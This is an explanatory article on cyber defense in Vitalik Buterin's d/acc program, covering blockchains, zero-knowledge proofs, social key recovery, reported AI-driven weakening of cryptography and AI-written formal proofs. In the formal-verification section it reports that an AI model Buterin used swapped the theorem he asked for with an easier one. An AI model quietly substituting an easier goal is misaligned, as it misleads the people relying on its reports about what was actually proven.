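# Cyber defense in Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism (d/acc)

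## What Buterin means by cyber defense

Cyber defense is one of the four parts of d/acc, a program for steering technology that Vitalik Buterin proposed in November 2023. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep under common rules so that no single operator can rewrite it). d/acc aims to speed up technologies that make people easier to protect and that spread power rather than concentrate it. Buterin uses "cyber defense" more narrowly than people ordinarily do, to mean defense against attacks on computers, accounts and networks in which reasonable people would agree who the attacker is.

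### Where the program came from

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for faster technological progress driven by markets. The effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement was making much the same argument. A month later Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay of about 10,000 words that Fortune (2023) presented as a response to Andreessen.

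Buterin agreed with the accelerationists on much. Technology has lengthened lives almost everywhere, and he thinks delaying it by even a decade would do great harm. He disagreed with them about its direction, arguing that the pursuit of profit will not select the technologies that protect people. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate moved governments and companies to pay for the research. He was just as wary of many plans for dealing with dangerous AI, since they give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best. d/acc is his attempt to avoid both relying on profit and concentrating power. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

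The "differential" in d/acc refers to an older idea. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues proposed that governments and funders influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that those that reduce risks arrive earlier. They used low-emission energy as their model. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a summary of the paper, they credit the concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Sandberg, one of the five co-authors, traces the practice much further back in a separate chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, to the Mohists of China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare in the hope of making aggression impractical. Buterin tells effective altruists that d/acc is a rebranding of this idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values, so what he adds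 is mostly a political argument.

### Why easy defense should favor free government

Buterin uses "attack" broadly, to mean acting against other people's interests in a way they feel they have to react to. Some technologies make attacks easier and others make them harder. Most people would agree that where defense has the advantage, fewer people die and less wealth is wasted.

Buterin argues that loose and democratic arrangements do badly where attack is easy. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he expects such conditions to lead either to a war of all against all followed by rule by the strongest, or to a self-appointed protector who stays in power permanently.

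He also thinks that decentralized groups are bad at dealing with wrongdoing, and *My techno-optimism* gives an example from his own experience. Buterin advised Gitcoin Grants, which uses a matching fund to top up donations to public projects. After a dispute over money going to Twitter influencers, he proposed letting donors pay to *reduce* a project's funding. Many people hated the idea. He took this as one instance of a general pattern, in which even quite democratic organizations leave the response to bad behavior to a central board. If he is right, each attack that technology blocks in advance leaves one less reason to rely on such a board. A more secure internet, for example, reduces the need to invade people's privacy to find individual hackers.

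The last premise is that technology can shape a society as terrain has in the past. Switzerland devolves power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and Buterin credits its survival partly to political strategy and partly to mountains. On the open steppe, by contrast, he told Rob Wiblin in a 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, the mindset is "conquer or be conquered", and that leads to the kind of government nobody wants. Defensive technology is meant to give the world the kind of protection that mountains provide.

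A few hand-picked landscapes are weak evidence for such a general claim, and castles fit it poorly, since they made defense easy but the society around them was feudal. Buterin acknowledges this problem in *d/acc: one year later*, where he says he means defense as in Switzerland or Zomia, the historically stateless highlands of Southeast Asia, and not the defense of lords in castles. He thereby concedes that easy defense is not enough, because it also matters who can afford it. The examples support the more modest conclusion that cheap, widely available defense helps free government last where other conditions for it are already in place.

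Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that anyone can sort technologies into offensive and defensive. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) points out that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. A group can also kill people by withholding a vaccine, but that does not make the vaccine a weapon. He thinks most technologies are in some sense dual use. Buterin had anticipated the objection in his essay with an analogy to freedom. People disagree about whether a welfare state reduces freedom through taxes or increases it by relieving people of worry, but they still use the word. He wrote that ambiguity at the edges is a chance to understand the principle better.

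That reply works if the hard cases lie at the edges, which Nielsen denies. The dispute is less of a problem for cyber defense than for some other fields, because some of its tools, such as a chip that guards a secret key, are of little use to an attacker. But an attacker can run a program that finds software flaws as easily as the software's owner can.

### The four parts and the line between them

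Buterin first separates the world of atoms from the world of bits. He divides the world of atoms by scale, and the world of bits by how hard it is to agree in principle on who the attacker is.

- **Physical defense** (atoms, large scale) includes military protection, but Buterin thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure. Starlink's satellite internet, which kept Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion, is his example.
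- **Bio defense** (atoms, small scale) covers disease, and perhaps one day nanotechnology. Filters that take viruses out of indoor air belong here.
- **Cyber defense** (bits, easy agreement) includes the secure chip in a phone, which goes on protecting its contents after an intruder has taken over the rest of the device.
- **Info defense** (bits, harder agreement) covers deception and manipulation. Buterin's favorite tool is Community Notes, the system on Twitter, now X, that shows a reader's correction under a post when people who usually disagree with each other both rate it well.

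In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin called the line between cyber and info defense "possibly a kind of distinction unique to myself". He seems to draw it because it determines who has to judge what counts as an attack. Cyber defense deals with acts that everyone agrees are attacks, such as breaking into an account, so engineers can build the protection in advance and, Buterin adds, often prove mathematically that it works. Info defense deals with cases where people disagree about what is false or fraudulent. The usual solution is an authority that decides for everyone, and info defense has to find an alternative, which is why he regards it as more collective.

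Buterin uses the hacked cryptocurrency wallet as his model of cyber defense. A wallet is the program that holds the secret key with which its owner authorizes payments. When a thief copies the key and empties the wallet, nobody sides with the thief. The network cannot detect the theft, however, because a payment signed with a stolen key looks exactly like one the owner signed. Agreement among people therefore does not enable a machine to recognize the attacker, but it does fix the goal, which is to keep the key out of everyone else's reach. Engineers can work on that without judging any particular payment.

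A denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until ordinary visitors cannot get through, is also easy to condemn but hard to distinguish from normal traffic. Site operators who guess wrong inconvenience legitimate visitors. Buterin complained to 80,000 Hours that many sites make him solve picture puzzles when he connects through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. He said people in much of Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia have the same problem. His qualification "in principle" matters here because people can agree that the flood is an attack without knowing which requests belong to it.

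Now suppose that a fraudster persuades a user to sign a transaction that gives away her savings. The key never left her wallet, and the signature is genuine. In *My techno-optimism* Buterin calls this an "intermediate case" and discusses it under info defense. What counts as a scam is less subjective than an opinion on some public controversy, he says, and more subjective than telling a hacker from a legitimate user. (Some Bitcoin loyalists, he remarked to Wiblin, will say that Ethereum is a scam.)

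There are two kinds of existing remedy. Rabby, an Ethereum wallet, simulates a transaction and shows the user the expected result before she signs, which doesn't require judging whether anyone is honest. MetaMask, another wallet, blocks websites on a list of known scams, and someone has to decide which sites belong on it. The same fraud therefore calls for tools from both sides of Buterin's line, so his criterion may be more useful for classifying defenses than for classifying attacks.

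The hardest case is the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program paid out money before it updated the balance of the person withdrawing, and in June 2016 someone used this flaw to withdraw repeatedly, taking ether worth tens of millions of dollars. Most people called it theft, but some argued that the code was the agreement every investor had accepted, so a withdrawal it permitted could not be stealing.

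Ethereum's users had to decide politically whether to alter the shared record and return the money. The majority chose to do so, while a minority kept the unaltered record going as Ethereum Classic. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin mentions this "DAO fork" only as one of several contentious decisions on which Carbonvote, a poll weighted by holdings of ether, helped show what people thought. He admits that a few wealthy holders dominated the result.

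Read literally, the criterion excludes the DAO exploit from cyber defense, although any security engineer would treat its cause as an ordinary bug. The criterion works well for intrusion, where someone gains access that the owner never gave, but it fails when the victim consented to the act or the system's rules allowed it, because people then disagree about what the consent or the rules meant. A precise written statement of what the fund's program was supposed to do would at least have given both sides something to argue from.

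### Protection without a gatekeeper

Corporate security departments, too, defend against attackers whom everyone recognizes as attackers, but Buterin also requires that protection not depend on a central gatekeeper.

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin counts the outcome of spam filtering as a setback, because the need to keep out spam has concentrated email in a few providers and made it very hard to run one's own mail server or start a rival service. By the usual standards of computer security, a large provider that filters out spam is doing its job. He makes a similar complaint about login walls. Twitter and other sites had begun to require visitors to log in before reading anything and to block VPN addresses, which makes it harder to use the internet in private. He attributes both trends to a *lack* of cyber defense. Where no tool can stop abuse directly, operators resort to admitting only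 those they can identify or already trust.

Buterin calls the wider danger "weaponized interdependence." Much of modern technology runs through a few choke points, and whoever operates one can use it to gather information, manipulate outcomes or shut particular people out. He suspected in 2023 that someone was already using this strategy against the blockchain industry.

By January 2025, Buterin had made decentralization part of the definition of d/acc. *d/acc: one year later* describes the core idea as shifting the balance toward defense without giving central authorities more power, because they are often the source of the risk themselves. Buterin has since said he prefers armoring the sheep to hunting down the wolves, in a passage that Daniel Kokotajlo quotes in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. The worry there is that a powerful AI could subvert a top-down defense system and use it to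 attack.

Some of Buterin's own examples only partly meet this demand. Phone makers also control the secure chips inside their phones, and a few organizations produce nearly all the browsers people use, so users of these tools avoid one kind of gatekeeper but still have to trust a manufacturer. Open code is of limited help. Nielsen observes that he could in principle modify his open-source browser, but that in practice "I'm stuck with what I'm given".

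### How the list of tools changed

Buterin opens the cyber defense section of *My techno-optimism* by conceding that security professionals think the state of computer security is "pretty terrible", but he then gives a reason for hope. Anyone able to hack into users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of that money has gone unstolen for over a decade. This is decent evidence that a well-guarded key can withstand determined attackers, but weaker evidence about the security of ordinary laptops, whose owners have much less reason to be careful.

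Buterin then lists recent improvements. Phones contain secure chips. Applications have moved into the browser, which sandboxes them, keeping them away from a user's other files. GrapheneOS for phones and QubesOS for desktop computers are operating systems hardened against attack. Developers are also trying to replace passwords with hardware-based login. He then turns to blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs, the technologies closest to his own work. Blockchains let people hold money and keep common records without a company as intermediary, and zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a fact, such as citizenship, without revealing anything else.

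That section doesn't mention formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets a written specification. When 80,000 Hours asked Buterin for examples of cyber defense months later, in 2024, he called code with mathematically proved properties "another really big one" and suggested that AI might help produce it. *d/acc: one year later* lists formal verification first among the technologies that he says are making much better cybersecurity possible, ahead of sandboxing and secure hardware. The list no longer includes replacements for passwords.

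Buterin mentions formal verification twice more in the 2025 essay. He says Ethereum's developers need it for their own wallets and contracts, and that it would also make everyone else less vulnerable to cyberattacks, possibly including attacks by a superintelligent AI. In his sketch of life in 2042, people share health data during an outbreak, and their personal AI assistants check formal proofs that the cryptography protecting the data works.

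Adding formal verification is a substantial change because it is the only tool on either list meant to show that software doesn't have a given flaw. Secure chips, sandboxes and hardened operating systems are designed for software that has flaws, and they limit what an intruder gains by finding one. Blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs reduce the need to trust a middleman, but they are also software and can have flaws, such as the one an attacker exploited to take funds from the DAO's investors.

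## What blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs protect, and what they assume

Blockchains rely on two simpler tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files with the same string. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered the message since it was signed.

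### What a blockchain adds to a signature

A signature shows that whoever holds a key approved a payment. It doesn't stop the holder from signing two payments that spend the same coin, since both signatures would be genuine. Banks prevent this by keeping the only authoritative ledger. A blockchain instead has many computers agree on one order of events, so the first payment goes through and the second fails. The computers gather payments into blocks, and each block includes the hash of the block before it. Changing an old entry breaks the link to every later block, so the alteration is obvious. In Ethereum, the participants who approve new blocks put up a deposit, which they can lose if they approve two conflicting histories.

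In *My techno-optimism* Buterin calls the result a "shared hard drive" and suggests using it against spam as well as for payments. A site that can't tell whether a thousand new accounts belong to a thousand people could ask for a small deposit from each, which would make mass registration expensive without requiring identification. He presents this only as a fallback, which is sensible because a deposit that poor users can afford won't deter a rich spammer.

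There are many failures that the shared record can't prevent. It accepts a payment signed with a stolen key, and it runs a faulty program exactly as written, as happened with the DAO. It can't establish whether a vault contains the gold that a digital token represents. If enough of the participants who approve blocks collude, they can keep someone's payments out. An owner who loses the key has no central operator to restore access. Everyone can also read the record, which is a serious defect for uses such as voting or medical data.

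### Proving something without showing it

Zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, address the privacy problem. They let a prover convince a doubtful verifier that a statement is true, and they must meet three conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Formally, the verifier must be able to produce a realistic record of the exchange alone, without the prover's secret.

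A standard illustration of a zero-knowledge proof uses two balls, one red and one green, and a color-blind verifier who suspects they are identical. The verifier holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, either swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them again. The prover then says whether he swapped them. If the colors differ, she is right every time. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right in each round. The probability that a cheating prover guesses right in all of 40 independent rounds is 2^-40, or about one in 1.1 trillion. The verifier still doesn't know which ball is red. He already knew whether he had swapped the balls each time, so he could have written out the record of correct answers himself.

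Forty rounds of conversation would be impractical on a blockchain or at a ticket gate. A ZK-SNARK replaces them with one short proof that anyone can check later. Its soundness is weaker, because a cheat who could solve certain mathematical problems could forge a proof, whereas the test with the balls works even against a cheat with unlimited computing power. Some SNARKs also need a setup step in which the participants create a secret value and then destroy it. Anyone who kept the value could forge proofs, and the forgeries would be hard to spot because a proof reveals nothing about its maker beyond the claim being proved.

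### Registering once with a passport

Buterin's main example is a person who proves that she is a unique citizen of some country without revealing which citizen she is. She might do this to register for an online vote.

1. Her country has signed the data on her passport's chip and published the public key for checking that signature.
2. Her phone reads the chip and makes a ZK-SNARK showing that she knows passport data with a valid signature from that country. The proof reveals neither the data nor the signature.
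3. The phone also hashes a secret together with the name of the vote. She publishes the result as a one-time tag, and the proof covers the tag too, so she can't invent one.
4. The organizer checks the proof and compares the tag with those already on the list. If she tries again, she produces the same tag and the organizer turns her away. For a different vote the tag is different, and nobody can connect the two.

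If the secret comes only from the passport data, the issuing state can identify voters even though the proof itself leaks nothing. The state holds everything needed to compute each citizen's secret, so officials can calculate the tag that each citizen would have produced for this vote and look for matches. A laptop can compute tens of millions of hashes in about a minute.

Letting the phone generate a random secret would stop the officials, but the holder could then generate another and vote twice. A workable design needs a secret that the state doesn't know and the holder can't change. One solution is for her to enroll once by adding a hash of her random secret to a public list that accepts one entry per passport. Later she proves that her secret matches an entry on the list without revealing which one. The state may be able to see that she enrolled, but not what she did afterwards.

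Even then, the scheme has the weaknesses of passports. A government can sign passports for people who don't exist and use them to cast votes, and people with two nationalities may be able to vote twice. A voter can also sell her secret, and anyone who forces her to hand it over can recompute all her tags and learn everything she did with them. Buterin raised the problem of coercion in 2025, when he warned that strict one-per-person identity carries risks even with zero-knowledge proofs.

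His working example in 2023 was Zupass, an application for holding tickets and memberships and proving facts about them. It began at Zuzalu, a two-month gathering in Montenegro that year, where hundreds of residents used it. Thousands of people later used it for tickets at Devconnect, an Ethereum conference. Zuzalu residents could also vote in Zupoll, an anonymous polling application, by proving that they were on the list of residents. Few people in these settings had much to gain by cheating.

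*d/acc* lists the use of ZK-SNARKs in government ID as part of the progress made during 2024, but gives no figures. That October, Buenos Aires added an identity system with zero-knowledge proofs to its city app, making it available to about 3.6 million residents. In 2025, Google began adding such proofs to Google Wallet so that people could show they were old enough to use a service. Age checks are an easier problem than voting because it does no harm if the same adult proves her age twice.

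### Friends as a backup for a key

Buterin proposes social recovery for wallet owners who lose their key. The wallet is a program on the blockchain that sends everyday payments when they are signed with one ordinary key. The owner also names several guardians, who might be relatives, friends or companies. If enough of them agree, they can replace the ordinary key with a new one, but they can't do anything else.

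Take a wallet with five guardians, any three of whom can replace the key. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of compromising each guardian, independently of the others. He needs at least three, and the probability of that is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

If each guardian has a 10% chance of being unreachable when the owner needs help, recovery fails about 0.86% of the time, because three or more guardians are unreachable. Requiring four guardians instead of three would cut the risk of theft to about 0.003%, but recovery would then fail about 8% of the time.

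All these figures depend on the guardians failing independently. If all five use the same wallet app and a flaw in it exposes them at once, the protection mostly disappears. Adding a 1% chance of such a shared failure to the individual risks raises the probability of theft from 0.12% to about 1.1%. If the guardians always fail together, five are no better than one, and the risks return to 5% and 10%. The number of guardians therefore matters less than whether they use different devices, live in different places and could be deceived by the same phone call. Guardians also can't stop a thief who steals the ordinary key and spends the money at once, unless the wallet delays large payments.

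### Why most cryptocurrency has stayed unstolen

Buterin's claim that most cryptocurrency has not been stolen holds up, although thefts are large in absolute terms. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted about $2.2 billion stolen in 2024 and more than $3.4 billion in 2025. The 2025 total is about 0.1% of the value of all cryptocurrency, which is roughly $3 trillion.

Almost half the 2025 total came from one theft in February, when thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that required several people's signatures. The thieves had tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed transactions, so the signers saw a routine transfer while approving a transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Because the signatures were genuine, the blockchain carried out the transaction as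 designed.

The theft is an example of correlated failure, since requiring several signers helps little when they all rely on the same page. It also supports part of Buterin's argument, because thieves with the resources of a state bypassed the cryptography instead of breaking it. But the low rate of theft is not only due to strong security. Coins whose owners have lost the keys count as unstolen, and the public record makes large stolen sums easy to trace and hard to spend. More importantly, thieves' failure to forge signatures over a decade doesn't rule out a mathematical discovery that would make forgery easier for everyone's keys at once.

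### If the mathematics turns out to be easier

Nobody has proved that the problems behind public-key cryptography are hard. Cryptographers trust them because many clever people have tried and failed to solve them efficiently. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argued that AI-powered mathematics might break these hardness assumptions. Evidence since then has made that worry much harder to dismiss.

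RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit challenge number. Standards bodies have long advised against 1,024-bit keys, and the typical RSA key today has at least 2,048 bits, which makes it far harder to factor. Gradual progress in factoring therefore mainly threatens old systems that nobody has upgraded.

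On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice problems. These problems underlie the leading "post-quantum" algorithms, which are designed to withstand a future quantum computer. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) stresses that the results concern this new generation of problems, not the ones in general use now. According to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), the proposed attack needs an astronomically large quantum computer and does not improve on the known attacks by ordinary computers.

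The more serious news concerned unpublished findings. On December 2, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Only four days earlier, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) had offered a reason to suspect that AI companies were not withholding encryption breakthroughs.

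Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics itself while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the US government's post-quantum standards are not affected. The companies did not name any affected algorithm, but they now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Making that change early is expensive, which suggests that the weaknesses are not minor.

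*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several comments from outsiders trying to work out which algorithms are weak. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his firm had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem covers RSA and elliptic curves, the other main family in use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. If so, that would matter a great deal to Buterin's program, because Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets sign with a 256-bit elliptic curve. Valsorda doesn't name that particular curve, so the danger to wallets depends on how general the weakness is.

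Some of the alarm comes from how cryptographers use the word "broken". The best publicly known attack on a good 256-bit curve takes around 2^128 steps. If someone found a method that took 2^100, cryptographers would call the curve broken, although 2^100 steps is still far too many to be practical. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change algorithms quickly. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) also rejects the word "cracked" but concludes that current systems will stay secure for less time than people expected.

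### Longer keys, new algorithms and a full break

Longer keys are enough when an attack takes less computation than before but the amount needed still rises steeply with key length, as it does for the known ways of factoring RSA numbers. Buterin considers this case the most likely. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (2026), he said that AI could reduce the security margin of some systems, and that developers might have to accept slower performance to use longer keys. He thought a complete break of existing algorithms unlikely. He also pointed out that an attack that looks faster on paper can be so complicated to run that it loses its advantage. He expects one period of disruption followed by stronger baseline protection, rather than an endless series of collapses.

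Replacing an algorithm is a much bigger job than lengthening its keys, and it becomes necessary when the underlying problem is too weak for longer keys to be a practical fix. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) describes a proposed upgrade that would replace Ethereum's current signature schemes and a related scheme for committing to data. A bank can change its encryption without involving its customers, but cryptocurrency owners generally have to move their own coins to a new kind of key, and those who have lost their keys can't.

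The replacement could also have weaknesses. Ishtiaque (2026) reports in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* that Buterin singled out lattice-based cryptography as a concern on October 8. He advised developers to prepare for flaws in both the old and the new systems, and he told holders not to rush their money between wallets. Owners in a hurry are good targets for fraud. Even so, hours after the NSA's warning, 50 bitcoins moved to newer addresses from each of four Bitcoin wallets that had been idle since the network's first year.

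In a full break, an attacker could calculate a secret key from the public one at an affordable price. Nobody has published evidence of this for the systems that protect wallets. A full break would defeat most of the protections described above at once. Social recovery would fail if all five guardians signed with the broken scheme. A forger could also sign passports for imaginary citizens, and a sound zero-knowledge proof would then certify them. For many of the proof systems in use, a break would allow new forgeries without exposing the data behind earlier proofs. However, an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them after the break.

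### The dispute over disclosure

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings. They have good reason to, since publishing an attack before people can upgrade would help thieves first. Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it, and that no one can count on keeping a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. If the weaknesses have always existed, pausing research in American laboratories would leave them for others to find.

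The US government may already have imposed such a pause. The companies' statement doesn't mention one, but *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a December 6 Reuters report that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI cryptography research. The NSA had also proposed that any further work require security clearances and give it a "first look" at the results. Soghoian objects that many cryptographers distrust the NSA, and that NIST, the civilian agency responsible for the standards, has not named any affected algorithms. His understanding is that the people who know which algorithms are affected have promised secrecy.

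This is awkward for d/acc, which is meant to protect people without gatekeepers. Ethereum's code and records are open to everyone, but a few companies and an intelligence agency decide who learns how weak its signatures might be. The developer of a small wallet has to plan an upgrade from remarks by people who have been briefed and Valsorda's interpretation of an advisory.

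## Proving code correct and keeping the trusted part small

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The specification states precisely what the program must do. The proof is written out in full logical detail, and another program, called a proof checker, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Testing covers only some inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried.

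A user has to trust the specification, because no checker can determine whether it describes the right behavior. She also has to trust the checker itself, the compiler that translates the code into machine instructions, and the processor that runs them. She doesn't have to trust the program or the proof, whoever wrote them, because the checker would reject a bad proof.

The checker is probably the safest item on that list. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. Lean checks every proof with a small piece of code called the kernel. The Lean project hosts a site where anyone can submit an independently written kernel, and a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug in one of them. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes an independent checker that can verify Lean's whole mathematics library and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original.

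### A transfer that creates money

Suppose a program keeps token balances and carries out a transfer like this:

1. Read the sender's balance and the receiver's balance.
2. Stop if the sender has less than the amount.
3. Set the sender's balance to its old value minus the amount.
4. Set the receiver's balance to its old value plus the amount.

Alice holds 10 tokens and sends 4 to herself. The program reads her balance as 10 both times, writes 6 in step 3 and overwrites it with 14 in step 4. She has gained 4 tokens and can repeat the transfer to gain more.

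A sensible specification would require that a transfer never change the total of all balances. Call the total T, the sender's balance s, the receiver's balance r and the amount m. If the sender and receiver are different, the new total is

T − s − r + (s − m) + (r + m) = T,

as required. If they are the same account, the only change is that s becomes s + m, so the new total is T + m. To finish the proof, someone would have to show that T + m = T, which is false whenever m is more than zero. The proof therefore gets stuck at exactly the case with the bug. Reading the receiver's balance after step 3 instead of before it solves the problem. Alice's balance then goes from 10 to 6 and back to 10, and the proof goes through.

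Suppose the programmer forgot to check who is requesting a transfer, so anyone can move anyone's tokens. The proof still succeeds, because each theft adds as much to one balance as it takes from another and the total never changes. Requiring the owner's signature before a balance can fall would rule out the theft, but a program that refuses every transfer would also meet that requirement. The specification must also require that valid transfers go through, and the method gives the programmer no way to know when the list of requirements is complete.

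Such gaps appear even in the specifications researchers use to measure progress. In *Proofs and Intuitions*, Feng and Sergey (2026) tested the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code against automatically generated inputs and found that 10% were too weak.

### Why Buterin expects proofs to become affordable

Machine-checked proofs have existed for nearly 60 years, but few programmers use them because they are so tedious to write. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines that researchers proved correct in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work. In *A shallow dive into formal verification* (May 2026), Buterin argues that AI removes most of this work. The AI can use the checker to test each attempt, so a developer can leave it running for hours without supervision and read only the final theorem. She does need to read that theorem, because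 a model Buterin was using once replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one.

That model, Leanstral, is small enough to run on his laptop, though slowly. This matters for d/acc because a developer who can produce proofs at home doesn't depend on a large AI company for her security.

Evidence from mathematics partly supports his optimism about cost. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* cites a 2005 estimate that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a week of work. OpenAI formalized its 166-page Navier–Stokes paper in 17 hours. A reader estimated the computing cost at $1 million to $2 million, so proving hard results quickly may still be expensive.

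Buterin also thinks proofs can make software faster. Programmers normally compromise between code that runs quickly and code that people can understand. They can instead write one version for speed and another for readability, prove that the two always behave identically, and have users run the fast one. A project called evm-asm is doing this for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), the component that executes programs on Ethereum.

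He recommends formal verification most strongly where the goal is much simpler than the code. His best example is the STARK, a kind of zero-knowledge proof system built on hash functions. The software is very complex, but its main security property fits in a sentence: if someone presents a valid proof that program P turns input x into output y, then P does turn x into y, unless someone has broken the hash function. A bug would be especially dangerous because a thief could use forged proofs to steal money, and forged proofs are hard to spot.

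His other targets are harder to specify. A zero-knowledge virtual machine proves that a program ran correctly, so other computers don't have to run it again. For the Ethereum version, developers would prove that the fast code matches a readable version, but both could contain the same mistake. Buterin considers a shared mistake much less likely than a flaw in some current implementation. Another target is the consensus protocol, the procedure a blockchain's computers use to agree on new blocks. He admits that it is hard to write down everything people want from one, but he wants developers to try because bugs have been common.

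Buterin gives a theorem about a quantum-resistant signature scheme built from hashes. Roughly, it implies that a signature on one message never contains everything a forger would need to sign a different one. He calls the formal statement barely readable, and in July 2026 he proposed a language for making theorem statements readable. That would address a weakness in his plan, which otherwise relies on people checking statements that few of them understand. A clear statement also makes a missing condition easier to notice, although someone still has to think of it.

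The underlying definitions need the same scrutiny. Yoichi Hirai, whose work on verified low-level code Buterin praises, suggests starting with simple programming languages. In *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (2026), he contrasts languages that take a few pages to describe with those that take tens of thousands.

### How verified software has failed

In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that a supposedly high-assurance library for quantum-resistant signatures, made by Cryspen (also called CE Labs), produced different keys and signatures on different machines from the same input. Buterin recounts that one function passed the wrong values to another on certain ARM processors, which corrupted a hash. Nobody had completed a proof for that part of the library. In a related Cryspen library, a malformed encrypted message could crash the program.

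Symbolic Software (2026), the consultancy of the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, complained that CE Labs had fixed the signature bug quietly and that outsiders had to file the security advisory. According to *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), CE Labs replied that no one had found bugs in the verified code itself. Both sides may be right, because a proof can hold for the part it covers while the product still fails. But a customer who chooses a library because it is "verified" has little reason to know which parts the proof covers.

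*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more deliberate test. Ten AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The blogger removed the proofs and documentation and had a Claude agent attack the code with automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million runs.

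It did find that a 156-byte archive that listed a false, enormous file size could crash the program, in a part that nobody had verified. A false size also exposed a flaw in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. When the runtime added 24 to a huge requested size, the number wrapped around to about 23, so the runtime set aside only 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. These results are good evidence for proofs where they apply, and they show why a list of trusted components has to include the runtime.

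Proofs about code also leave out physical effects. An attacker who measures a device's power use during many encryptions can sometimes work out the key, even if the program is flawless. Researchers have tried to prove resistance to such attacks, but their proofs depend on models of what the attacker can measure, and real circuits leak information in ways the models omit.

Buterin concedes that "provable correctness" can't mean agreement with what people intended, because nobody can fully describe human intentions to a computer. He proposes stating the intention in several ways, such as a readable program, a set of tests and a list of properties suggested by ten friends, and having the computer check that they agree. This catches many mistakes, but it can't catch a mistaken assumption that everyone shares.

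### What AI-written proofs have cost and found

The best-documented example concerns Move, a language for programs that handle money on the Sui and Aptos blockchains. Its "borrow checker" rejects programs that might use a reference to data that no longer exists. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the checker and a proof in Lean that the programs it accepts are free of such errors. One researcher working with Claude produced about 39,000 lines in 27 working days.

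The Lean project's estimate for the same work without AI is 5 to 6 months, while the paper's is a person-year. The speedup is four or five times by the first estimate and about eight or nine by the second. Both figures are guesses, since nobody did the work without AI for comparison. The researcher was also an expert who kept correcting Claude, which was good at routine cases and repairs but repeatedly tried to prove false statements.

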